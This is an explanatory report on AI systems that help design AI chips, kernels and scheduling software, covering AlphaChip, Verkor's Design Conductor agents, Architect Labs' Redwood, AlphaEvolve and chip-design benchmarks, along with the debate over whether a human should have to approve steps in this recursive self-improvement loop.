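# AI systems that design AI hardware, and whether this should be restricted

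## What does it mean for AI to improve the hardware it runs on?

Large AI systems run on specialised computer chips, and companies now use AI to help design the next generation of those chips. Better chips allow better AI, which may in turn design better chips. This loop is one form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which is then better at making AI. Engineers already use a weak version of it. A strong version, in which AI systems develop their own hardware with little help from people, does not yet exist. Researchers disagree about how quickly it would proceed and whether anyone should prevent it.

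### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

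The better-known version came three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes omit this condition when they quote him.

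Good's argument gives a reason to think that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, but not that each new design would arrive sooner than the last. Each generation might be harder to improve than the one before. The argument also leaves out the time that people or machines need to build each design. This omission matters most for hardware, which Good had in mind at least as much as programs. He wrote that a machine could improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment".

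Discussion of recursive self-improvement today is more often about software. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ties the current use of the term to AI systems' growing ability to write code without supervision. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the term more narrowly as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic judges that "we are not there yet". It also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026.

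How much such help speeds up AI progress is harder to establish. In a report that Anthropic commissioned, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that a recent year of progress on Anthropic's benchmark scores would have taken two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. As Salvaggio points out, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

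### Three feedback loops

Good's single "machine" covers several different kinds of work. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, separates them into three loops. Each loop would be complete once AI did all the work in the second column of the table below.

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | What improves | What must happen before the next round |
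|---|---|---|---|
| Software loop | Research and engineering at AI companies | Algorithms, data and training methods, on existing chips | Training a new model (months) |
| Hardware loop | Research and design at chip companies | The performance of each chip | Fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of chips (many months) |
| Production loop | Building, supplying and running chip factories, from mining onwards | The number of chips | Building new factories (years) |

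Forethought calls the hardware loop the "chip technology feedback loop". It includes companies that do very different work. Nvidia designs chips. TSMC is a foundry, which manufactures chips that other firms design. ASML builds the machines foundries use to print circuits onto silicon.

Forethought expects automation to arrive in the order of the table. Software comes first because the work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can observe their own staff and generate the data they need to automate it. The short wait between rounds also gives them a strong incentive to start there. Chip research is also mostly thinking and computer work, but specialists outside the AI companies hold much of the knowledge and pass it on from master to apprentice. The tasks are also more varied, and researchers often need a physical experiment to test an idea. Factories come last because automating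 them requires capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

These reasons depend on the type of work, so they apply to some parts of the hardware loop more than others. ASML's engineers have to build new machines and install them in factories before anyone benefits. Chip designers, however, get much of their feedback from programs that simulate and check a circuit before it is made, and Forethought notes that factories can often start printing a new design immediately. Chip design could therefore be automated well before the rest of the hardware loop, perhaps not long after software.

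The software and hardware loops would also overlap. Software would keep improving while AI took over chip research, and gains in each would speed up the other. Researchers at Forethought think the two loops together could produce an intelligence explosion even if software alone could not, and they put the probability that the hardware loop would accelerate by itself at roughly 65%.

### Accelerators and computing power

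An AI model consists largely of numbers, often many billions of them. To run it, a computer repeatedly multiplies those numbers by others and adds up the results. An ordinary processor handles a modest number of these calculations at once. An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, with thousands of small calculating units side by side and fast memory to supply them with data. Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best-known example. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon and Microsoft also design their own.

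Accelerators are used for both training and inference. Training adjusts the model's numbers step by step until its outputs are good. During inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. Some chips suit only one of these uses. OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, is for inference, so the company depends heavily on Nvidia and others for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

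More computing power makes AI more capable in several ways. Developers can train a larger model on more data, let a trained model work on a problem for longer before it answers, run more copies of it at once, and test more research ideas in the same time. Researchers measure calculation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. The report attributes the rapid advance of AI to better algorithms and larger, higher-quality datasets as well as to computing power.

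Researchers often combine hardware and software progress in one quantity, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company doubles its computing power and also finds a training method that needs half the calculation, its effective compute rises fourfold. Forethought's figures imply that a thousandfold rise produces a jump in capability about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the recent relationship between compute and capability continues. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so one new chip that is twice as fast contributes only about a tenth of such a jump. To change much, the hardware loop would have to repeat many times or combine with better software and more spending.

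Hardware could matter more as AI takes over research. The supply of skilled people is currently one of the limits on progress. Anthropic argues that if AI systems could build their own successors without human help, the pace of progress would depend entirely on how much computing power they had, or on how quickly they found more efficient algorithms.

### From specification to data centre

A chip begins as a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how fast it must run and how much power it may use. Engineers turn the specification into RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what the circuit does on each tick of its clock. They then carry out verification, simulating the design and mathematically proving some of its properties to check that it meets the specification. They do this before manufacture because the circuit can't be changed afterwards. *The Dawn of Agentic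 EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts verification at more than 60% of the design cycle.

Engineers next lay out the chip using electronic design automation (EDA) tools, which turn the RTL into a physical plan of the chip and check it. One program converts the RTL into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them. Others place those components on the silicon, route the wires and confirm that signals will arrive on time. After a final round of checks against the foundry's rules, the company sends the foundry the finished layout, a step called tape-out.

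Chip design is harder to automate as a whole than in parts because its stages depend on one another. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a long series of handoffs, in which each tool or engineer must produce something the next can use. If an AI system rewrites a netlist to save power, but a check finds that the new netlist behaves differently from the old one, the layout stage cannot use it. An out-of-date file of timing requirements can spoil a layout even when the circuit is sound.

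Once tape-out ends the design work, the foundry still has to manufacture the chip, and engineers have to test the physical chip. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* lists the remaining steps for Jalapeño as validation and early testing, installation in servers that Celestica builds, and deployment in OpenAI's data centres. AI that only speeds up design does not shorten any of these steps.

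How much computing an installed chip delivers depends on its software. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator, and a poor kernel leaves the calculating units idle until data arrives. Scheduling software decides which job runs on which chips and when, and poor scheduling leaves whole machines idle. Improving either needs no factory, but a company that trains the same model in half the time on the same machines gains about as much as if it had bought twice as many. This report therefore counts kernels and scheduling as training infrastructure, together with the chips. Hardware and software are also hard to separate in practice, since OpenAI designed Jalapeño with the aim that AI could program it.

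### Degrees of automation

People use the phrase "AI designs chips" for arrangements that leave very different amounts of the work to people. In the most modest, engineers use AI as a tool, as they did for Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI reports that its own models accelerated parts of the design and optimisation, but it also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between hardware and software teams, so the nine months don't show how much AI contributed. Still, models helped design a chip that will run later models, which makes this a hardware loop with people at every step.

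A more ambitious arrangement has AI complete a whole design from a specification that people wrote. In March 2026, the company Verkor described such a system in *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Its AI agent was given a 219-word requirements document for a general-purpose processor and, in twelve hours and without further human help, produced several versions of a verified layout ready for tape-out. The processor is roughly on a par with a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. People did more work than the document's length suggests, because the agent needed tight, measurable requirements and somebody had to know which ones mattered.

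In a closed loop, AI would also set the goals. It would decide what the next chip should be good at, judge whether the result was worth manufacturing, and start the next round with the AI that the new chip made possible. The scales that engineers use to grade automation do not go this far. Zang and colleagues' scale, adapted from the levels for self-driving cars, runs from L0, manual layout, to L4, at which AI carries the design from RTL to finished layout but a human still "defines intent". Vendors number their levels differently. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, places its ChipStack agent at "Level 5 autonomy", according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*, but the agent carries out design and verification work for engineers who can inspect and guide it, and it does not choose what to build.

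Some companies want to go further. Ricursive Intelligence, which trained its own language model to power a chip-design platform, describes its purpose in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* as "closing the loop between AI and the hardware that fuels it". The main obstacle is judgement. A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

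Anthropic likewise reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, though its tests suggest that the gap is narrowing. The company identified 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models to propose the next step. A separate Claude model judged the best model's proposal better than the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These tests concern AI research, and models' judgement about chips may develop at a different rate.

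These differences matter for oversight because they determine which steps have a human in the loop, meaning that work cannot continue until a person has done or approved the step. When AI is a tool, nearly every step needs a person. When AI works from a human specification, people may be needed only at the beginning and again before tape-out. In a closed loop, a person would be needed only at steps where someone had deliberately required one.

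People disagree about whether to require steps that need a person, or to restrict this use of AI altogether. The strongest reason for restriction is that flaws in today's models could compound as the models build their successors, a danger that Anthropic itself describes. Each step that needs a person is a chance to notice a flaw and stop. The strongest reason against restriction is that if only careful developers obey a limit, the least cautious could catch up, leaving everyone less safe.

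## How much of chip design can AI already do?

AI can do most of the individual tasks in digital chip design, and on small designs it can now do them in sequence without human help. Google has used AI since about 2020 to lay out parts of the accelerators that train its models. But nobody has yet shown an AI system taking a large commercial chip from a written brief to working silicon by itself. The most ambitious designs of 2026 ran only in simulation or on reprogrammable test hardware.

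### AlphaChip

An accelerator contains many large circuit blocks, such as memories and memory controllers, and engineers have to decide where to place each one on the silicon. If two connected blocks are far apart, signals between them take longer and use more power. If blocks are too close together, there may be no room for the wires. Engineers can spend weeks or months on this step, because moving one block changes the wiring of its neighbours.

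In 2020, a Google team led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini published a method that automatically places a chip's blocks, which the company later named AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to choose those that score well. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the process to learning a board game. The program starts with an empty grid, places one block at a time and receives its score only after placing the last one.

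In the version that the team published in the journal Nature in 2021, the score was:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, and density measures how tightly components fill each area. Engineers choose the weights λ and γ to set how much each one matters. All three quantities are quick estimates, because a full analysis takes too long to run on each of the many thousands of layouts the program tries. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee a good chip, and engineers still have to run the full analysis on the final layout.

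AlphaChip can also apply what it learned on one chip to another. Its neural network represents a chip as a set of components and the connections between them. Google trains the network on blocks from earlier TPUs, such as memory controllers and data buffers, then runs it on the blocks of a new chip. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaChip produces a layout in hours and gets faster and better as it works on more blocks.

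Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in every TPU generation from the 2020 paper up to Trillium, the sixth. Over the last three of those generations, AlphaChip laid out a growing share of the chip, and Google reports that the wires were shorter on average than in its engineers' layouts. Google has also used AlphaChip for Axion, a general-purpose processor, and the chip designer MediaTek has adapted the method for its products.

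Other researchers disputed whether AlphaChip was better than existing methods. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the work, reconstructing the parts of the code that Google hadn't released. The group found that a commercial layout tool and simulated annealing often gave better results. Simulated annealing is a 1980s method that makes random changes to a layout, keeping those that improve it and, early in the search, some that don't.

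Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who has worked for the toolmaker Synopsys, made a broader criticism in *The False Dawn* (2023). He argued that the Nature paper left out data and details needed to reproduce its results. He also thought its baselines were weak, because it mainly compared its method with human designers whose work outsiders could not inspect, rather than with the best commercial tools.

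Goldie, Mirhoseini and their Google colleague Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Kahng's group had not run their method as published. They said the group had skipped the initial training on other chips, used much less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on older chip technologies. But the group could not have downloaded an already trained version of AlphaChip, because Google did not release one until 2024.

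Google has repeatedly used AlphaChip's layouts when its engineers could have kept their own, which is good evidence that the layouts were fit to manufacture. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats a well-tuned commercial tool. Only Google can run that comparison on TPU blocks, because the block designs are confidential.

Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. The company wants to automate all of chip design, not only placement. In *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, hopes that AI will handle every stage from architecture to physical layout, so that a design takes days instead of two to three years, though this is not yet a result.

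AlphaChip never closed the hardware loop. It helped lay out the TPUs that train Google's Gemini models, but it is a separate, specialised program, so a better Gemini did not make it better at placing blocks. An agent built on a language model, however, can improve whenever that model does.

### Designing a processor from a written brief

Language models can do many more kinds of design work than AlphaChip, because most of chip design is writing code and reading text. An agent can write RTL, run the EDA tools with short scripts, read their reports and try again. In one well-documented example, Design Conductor, an agent from the company Verkor, took twelve hours to turn a 219-word brief into a layout for a processor named VerCore.

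Verkor wanted a simple processor that handles instructions in order and in five stages, like an assembly line. It had to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and score as highly as possible on CoreMark, a standard speed test, with a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz. The agent also received the manuals for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, and a program called Spike that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

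The agent began with a design proposal describing each of the five stages and how results would pass between them. It reviewed the proposal before writing any RTL. For the multiplier, it traced seven situations one clock cycle at a time and listed two major concerns and three minor ones. It kept revising the proposal as later steps revealed problems.

Next, it wrote the RTL one module at a time, with tests for each module, and moved on only when those tests passed. It then joined the modules and ran whole programs on both a simulation of VerCore and Spike. The contents of memory and of the processor's registers (its small internal stores) should always match between the two. In one run they diverged at the third value written, because VerCore had put it in the wrong register.

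To find the cause, the agent converted the recorded signals into a table and worked through them. The error came from a jump instruction, which tells the processor to continue from somewhere else in the program. VerCore had already fetched the instruction after the jump and should have discarded it, but executed it instead. Krishna and colleagues describe the agent tracing faults like this to their source, fixing them and running the test again.

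When the test programs ran correctly, the agent turned to timing. A signal has to get through the circuit's logic between one tick of the clock and the next, and engineers call the time left over its slack:

slack = time available − time the signal takes

A design meets its timing target only if its slowest path has a slack of zero or more. At 1.6 GHz, clock ticks are 625 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) apart. The agent read the timing reports and rewrote the RTL to shorten slow paths, for instance by splitting the multiplier into four balanced steps. It also took several versions of the processor through to layout to compare their real timing.

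The best version reached 1.48 GHz, or 676 picoseconds per clock cycle, so its slowest path took about 50 picoseconds too long to meet the target. Verkor stopped the agent after a certain amount of computation, and a longer run might have come closer.

VerCore exists as a layout and a set of simulations, not as a chip. The layout uses ASAP7, a model of 7-nanometre manufacturing that universities use for research but no foundry offers. To make the processor, a company would have to redo the layout for a real manufacturing process, which could change the clock rate.

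Krishna and colleagues report several weaknesses in the agent. It sometimes read RTL as if the lines ran one after another, as in ordinary software, although they describe pieces of hardware that work at the same time. It once concluded that fewer lines of code would mean a faster circuit. When a design missed its timing target, it tried to restructure the whole processor before looking for a simpler cause. When the brief didn't set a limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. Verkor concluded that experienced architects would still need to guide such systems.

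The task was also easy in some ways. Engineers have published many RISC-V processor designs, and the language models inside Design Conductor were probably trained on some of them. Verkor calls this objection specious but admits that the agent rediscovered a feature of the original MIPS processor, a classic five-stage design.

Other groups have since obtained similar results. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a plain-language description of a RISC-V processor. Without human intervention after that, the agent went from a minimal processor to a small system on a chip, which combines a processor with supporting circuits. Its layout passed the final physical checks.

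### Designing AI accelerators

A simple processor isn't much use for training or running AI. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) asked a rebuilt version of their agent, using language models released in April 2026, to design a circuit that speeds up a language model's replies. This task is closer to the hardware loop.

A language model stores intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. This cache can take up a large part of an accelerator's memory. Google researchers had published a method of compressing it, called TurboQuant. Verkor gave its agent the TurboQuant papers, an existing software version and a brief of about a page. The agent's design, VerTQ, makes the cache 4.3 times smaller and works directly on the compressed data. Verkor knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent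 is unlikely to have copied a finished design.

In about 80 hours, the agent chose the architecture, wrote the RTL, tested each module, produced the layout and connected a simulation of the circuit to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. VerTQ contains 5,129 arithmetic units. Measured by cost, the agent used about twelve times as much computation on VerTQ as its predecessor used on VerCore.

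Verkor has not had VerTQ manufactured. The agent laid it out to run at 125 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure by loading a new file. The brief left the connection to a physical FPGA for later, so the tests took place in simulation. Verkor estimates that a manufactured version would measure 5.7 square millimetres in one of TSMC's 16-nanometre processes.

Testing was limited too. The agent simulated the circuit with all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, but with a context of only 64 tokens (about 50 words). Verkor did not have enough simulation servers for a larger test, and gives 32,000 tokens as an example. A short context could easily miss faults that appear only when the cache fills up or small rounding errors accumulate. The brief also told the agent not to build error-handling circuitry, which a commercial product would probably need.

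Krishna and colleagues found the new agent much better at architecture than the old one, but not always sensible. When asked how many arithmetic units a design contained, it might spend 20 minutes rechecking an answer it already had. It sometimes proposed complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to a layout script would have been enough. It also set overly ambitious goals, such as clock rates the design could not reach.

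In August 2026, Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, announced a more complete accelerator called Redwood, for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification. *Redwood* (2026), the company's technical paper, reports that an AI system then took under two weeks to produce the RTL, the tests, the mathematical proofs of correctness and the software that runs on the chip, and that nobody edited its work. When the architects changed the specification, the system could redesign, recheck and reload the hardware within 48 hours.

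Unlike VerTQ, Redwood has run on physical hardware. Architect Labs loaded a small version onto an FPGA and used it to run language models with several billion parameters. It demonstrated the system live at a chip-design conference, according to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese report that translates much of the paper.

The company's comparison with Nvidia uses a projection of Redwood's performance. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that Architect Labs measured Redwood on the FPGA at 250 MHz and used the results to model a version made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process. It then compared the model with measurements of a real Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. The modelled Redwood produced output 1.75 times as fast with about 47% less power, or roughly 3.4 times the performance per watt.

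This kind of projection can be wrong because engineers have to estimate a dedicated chip's power use and speed from an FPGA, which uses more power and runs more slowly. The manufactured chip might also need a lower clock rate than the one used in the model. Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*. Nvidia has announced a faster successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027, so a manufactured Redwood might face a stronger competitor than the one in the comparison.

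Architect Labs also says that a Qwen model running on Redwood helped design the next version by finding improvements to the circuit's timing and its kernels. The company describes this as an early step towards recursive self-improvement. The work shows all the parts of a hardware loop operating together on a small scale, but another company had already trained Qwen, so Redwood did not make the model possible.

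People also chose what Redwood should be good at, and they did the same for Frostbite, a general-purpose processor that AI agents designed in late 2026. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that people picked 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them to tune their designs. In tests before manufacture, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional simple processor. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning. Most of the gain therefore carried over to new programs, but some came from fitting the design to the ten tuning programs.

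A few AI-assisted designs have gone to a foundry, including OpenAI's Jalapeño, which engineers worked on throughout, and TPUs that used AlphaChip's layouts but were otherwise designed by people. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing a group of AI agents took a small circuit to tape-out in five weeks of evenings and weekends. The circuit went onto a community shuttle, a manufacturing run in which many small designs share the cost. Such shuttles let individuals try out AI-designed circuits, but these small designs don't test whether agents can handle a chip with billions of transistors.

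At the end of 2025, Zang and colleagues wrote that no language-model agent had completed the tape-out of an industrial-grade chip without human help. VerTQ and Redwood came closer to industrial-grade complexity, but neither has been manufactured.

### Success rates on benchmarks

Companies choose which of their designs to publicise, so benchmarks give a better idea of how often agents fail. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PDAGENT-BENCH*, tested eleven language models on physical design, the stage that turns a netlist into a layout. Their 353 problems range from textbook questions to complete layouts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best results on most of them:

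| Task | GPT-5.5, first attempt | GPT-5.5, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about basic concepts | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| Finding the cause of a problem | 73.3% | 77.4% |
| Writing scripts to check that a netlist matches its RTL | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Writing scripts for late fixes to a layout | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Writing layout scripts for a Synopsys tool | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Writing layout scripts for a Cadence tool | 42.2% | 51.1% |

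The models showed a good deal of knowledge about physical design but often could not operate the tools. About 92% of the failed scripts used the right command with the wrong settings. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of public examples, since commercial EDA tools are expensive and companies keep their scripts private. Forethought expects the need for this kind of specialist knowledge to slow the automation of chip research. But errors in settings are easier to fix than a poor grasp of the subject, and a newer model, or one with access to the manuals, might make far fewer of them.

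The results for complete layouts support this. Without extra help, an agent failed in the early stages, such as setting up the design and planning where blocks would go. Li and colleagues then gave it a library of example scripts and advice from senior engineers. With the library, it met the timing target and removed every violation of the manufacturing rules on the three designs for which they report detailed results. One of these, an encryption circuit, had 303 violations after the agent first connected the wires and none at the end.

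The three designs were small. The largest had about 35,000 cells, the basic units of a circuit, while an Nvidia accelerator in the same benchmark has nearly 1.5 million. The tests also left out the standard check that the finished layout still matches the original circuit.

The same team tried its agent on the problem AlphaChip had tackled, which is where to place a chip's blocks. The agent used a general-purpose model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, to place the blocks based on images of the layout. On five test designs, it matched or beat seven specialised placement methods at meeting timing targets. The model also had the engineers' instructions to work from, so the test did not compare AI with human expertise.

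Agents do better on accelerator circuits when they don't have to write RTL themselves. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou et al., 2026) tested two models on nine tasks, including parts of a language model's calculations and image processing for robots. When the models wrote RTL directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol produced a working design that fitted on the target FPGA for all nine tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for six.

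The researchers then let the models describe each circuit in C++, a common programming language, and used a compiler to turn the description into RTL. This time all 18 attempts worked, and the circuits ran 2.3 times as fast on average. In one task the circuit had to search thousands of overlapping boxes in an image. Gemini needed only two short instructions to make the compiler build a circuit that processed 256 boxes at once, while the circuit it wrote directly in RTL handled at most 32. But the faster circuit used about twenty times as much of one of the FPGA's main resources, and on two small tasks GPT-5.6-sol's own RTL was faster than the compiler's.

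The agents could also improve on the compiler's work. One circuit had to multiply a number q by both a minimum and a maximum value and keep the larger result. The compiler built two multipliers for this. Gemini cut this to one by checking the sign of q first, since the maximum always gives the larger result when q is positive and the minimum when q is negative. With refinements like this, the average speed rose to 2.6 times that of the directly written RTL. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the exact ratios could change if someone repeated them.

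There is much less evidence about complete accelerators. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey from November 2026, names VerTQ as the most direct example of an agent designing AI hardware. Its second example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which simplified one arithmetic circuit in a TPU. The survey concludes that researchers have hardly tested whether current methods work for the arithmetic and memory systems of large training chips. These chips matter most to the hardware loop.

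### Why verification is the hard part

Mistakes in a chip are expensive to correct after manufacture. A foundry prints each layer of a chip with a patterned plate called a mask, and Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a full set for a 2-nanometre process at more than $30 million. If engineers discover a serious flaw in the finished chip, they may have to change the design, buy new masks and wait for another batch. Companies therefore try to find every serious flaw before tape-out, which is why verification takes up much of the design cycle.

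They can't do this by trying every possible input, even for a tiny circuit. Design Conductor 2.0 also built a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers. Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 possible combinations, or about 18 billion billion. At 896 million calculations a second, the finished unit would take about 650 years to run them all. The agent tested 918,000 combinations, some random and some it chose because they often cause errors. It used about twice as much computation on this unit as the earlier agent used on all of VerCore, mainly because of the testing.

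A test also needs a correct answer to compare with. VerCore was checked against Spike, and the adding unit against a trusted mathematical library. A company that invents a new kind of accelerator may have no such reference for the whole chip, so an agent has to work out the correct behaviour from the specification. If it misreads the specification, it can make the same mistake in the design and in the tests, and the design will pass.

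Even with a reference, it can be hard to tell a fault from a harmless difference. VerTQ used 16-bit numbers where it could, to save space, so its results differed slightly from those of the software version. The agent had to trace each discrepancy to its cause. Most came from reasonable compromises between accuracy and space, but one came from a fault in a circuit that calculated exponentials. Its formula was too inaccurate for some inputs, so the agent replaced it with a more precise one.

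Companies often report a percentage called coverage to show how thoroughly they have tested a design. Architect Labs reports at least 95% coverage for every block of Redwood. This means the tests ran nearly all the code and produced nearly all the situations on a list of those the AI system had to check. It doesn't show that the list was complete or that the tests would have detected a wrong result.

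Researchers can measure this second problem by planting faults in a correct design and counting how many the tests catch. Wang and colleagues did this with assertions, which are statements about a circuit that should always be true, such as "the buffer never accepts data when it is full". Across 83 designs, the assertions their agent wrote caught only 18.3% of the planted faults, compared with 10.2% for the underlying model without the agent's extra tools. A design can therefore pass every check that an agent has written and still contain serious errors. Engineers would normally use other tests as well, which could catch some of the faults that the assertions missed.

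Agents also make the opposite mistake, rejecting circuits that are correct. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, a much older model, Wang and colleagues' agent wrote complete test programs for small circuits. Almost all of the programs ran, but only 56% of first attempts accepted a correct circuit. An engineer who relied on the rest would have spent time looking for faults that did not exist.

Formal verification avoids the problem of untested inputs by proving mathematically that an assertion about the circuit holds for every input. It still depends on choosing the right assertions. For example, a tool could prove that a buffer never overflows even though the circuit sends the buffer's contents to the wrong place. Formal tools proved about 58% of the assertions that Wang and colleagues' agent wrote and found counterexamples to a third of them. A counterexample can mean that either the design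 or the assertion is wrong, and someone has to work out which.

With an FPGA, engineers can run real programs on a design at high speed before anyone buys masks, and can correct a mistake by loading a new file. Architect Labs reports that Redwood's first RTL worked on its FPGA with no faults found. But an FPGA's physical circuits differ from the final chip's, so it can't show whether the manufactured version will overheat, lose signals to electrical interference or miss its timing target.

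Human engineers find all this difficult too. According to an industry figure in 凤凰网's translation of the Redwood paper, only 14% of chip projects have a first manufactured version that works as intended, the lowest share in nearly two decades. The translation adds that 75% of projects run late. AI agents therefore don't have to be perfect to compete with human teams. The paper also says these figures suggest that AI has sped up individual tasks without yet improving whole projects, even though makers of EDA tools report productivity gains of up to ten times.

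Faster design also gives people more to check. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck in their work with Design Conductor 2.0. The only remedy they had found was to have the engineers think through the most important limits on power, speed and size before the agent started.

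## How is AI speeding up the rest of the training infrastructure?

AI also writes and tunes the software that runs on accelerators, and companies can deploy these improvements much sooner than a new chip. Google and Meta use such AI-written code across their data centres. It has shortened Gemini's training by about 1% and sped up the training of one of Meta's advertising models by more than 25%. Individual pieces of code often speed up by much more than training as a whole, because each piece accounts for only part of the work.

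### Why software improvements arrive sooner

A company can load a better kernel onto chips it already owns, whereas a better chip design is no use until a foundry has made the chip and the company has tested and installed it. Until recently, writing the kernel was the slow part. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by Meta's engineers, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip. Meta needs thousands of kernels, many of which become obsolete when a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

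AI has cut the time needed for kernel work from weeks to hours at Meta, and from months to days for one important kernel at Google. Engineers still have to test the result before relying on it. A better scheduling rule can improve every machine in a fleet as soon as the company installs it.

Software can only make fuller use of the performance a chip already has. Once a chip's calculating units are busy nearly all the time, further gains must come from a better chip or from algorithms that need less arithmetic.

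### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an agent that improves programs by repeated trial and selection. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, a person decides what a program should achieve and the agent works out how. An engineer supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

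1. It takes an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit, giving the lines to replace and the new lines.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator, starting with small, easy tests so that it can discard bad candidates cheaply.
4. It saves promising programs in the database, where later rounds can build on them.

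When engineers used the method to speed up calculations on encrypted data, only the top-ranked correct programs went back into the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The database also keeps programs that work in different ways, because a search that always started from the best program so far could get stuck.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, Flash and Pro. Flash, which is faster, explored many ideas, while Pro, which is more capable, supplied deeper suggestions (Google DeepMind, 2025). When Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, the results were worse. AlphaEvolve therefore improves when Gemini does, unlike AlphaChip, and it has in turn shortened Gemini's training.

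AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score the result. Kernels are ideal because a computer can run and time them. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, which is enough to train a small model but not a large one. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks needing manual experiments are out of scope.

### What AlphaEvolve has improved at Google

Google's main results, from 2025 and from a May 2026 update, are easy to misread because some describe one component and others a whole system:

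| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain on that part | Gain for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | Fewer idle cores and less idle memory | 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel | 23% faster | 1% less Gemini training time |
| Attention kernel | 32% faster | No figure |
| Cache policy | Found in two days instead of months | No figure |
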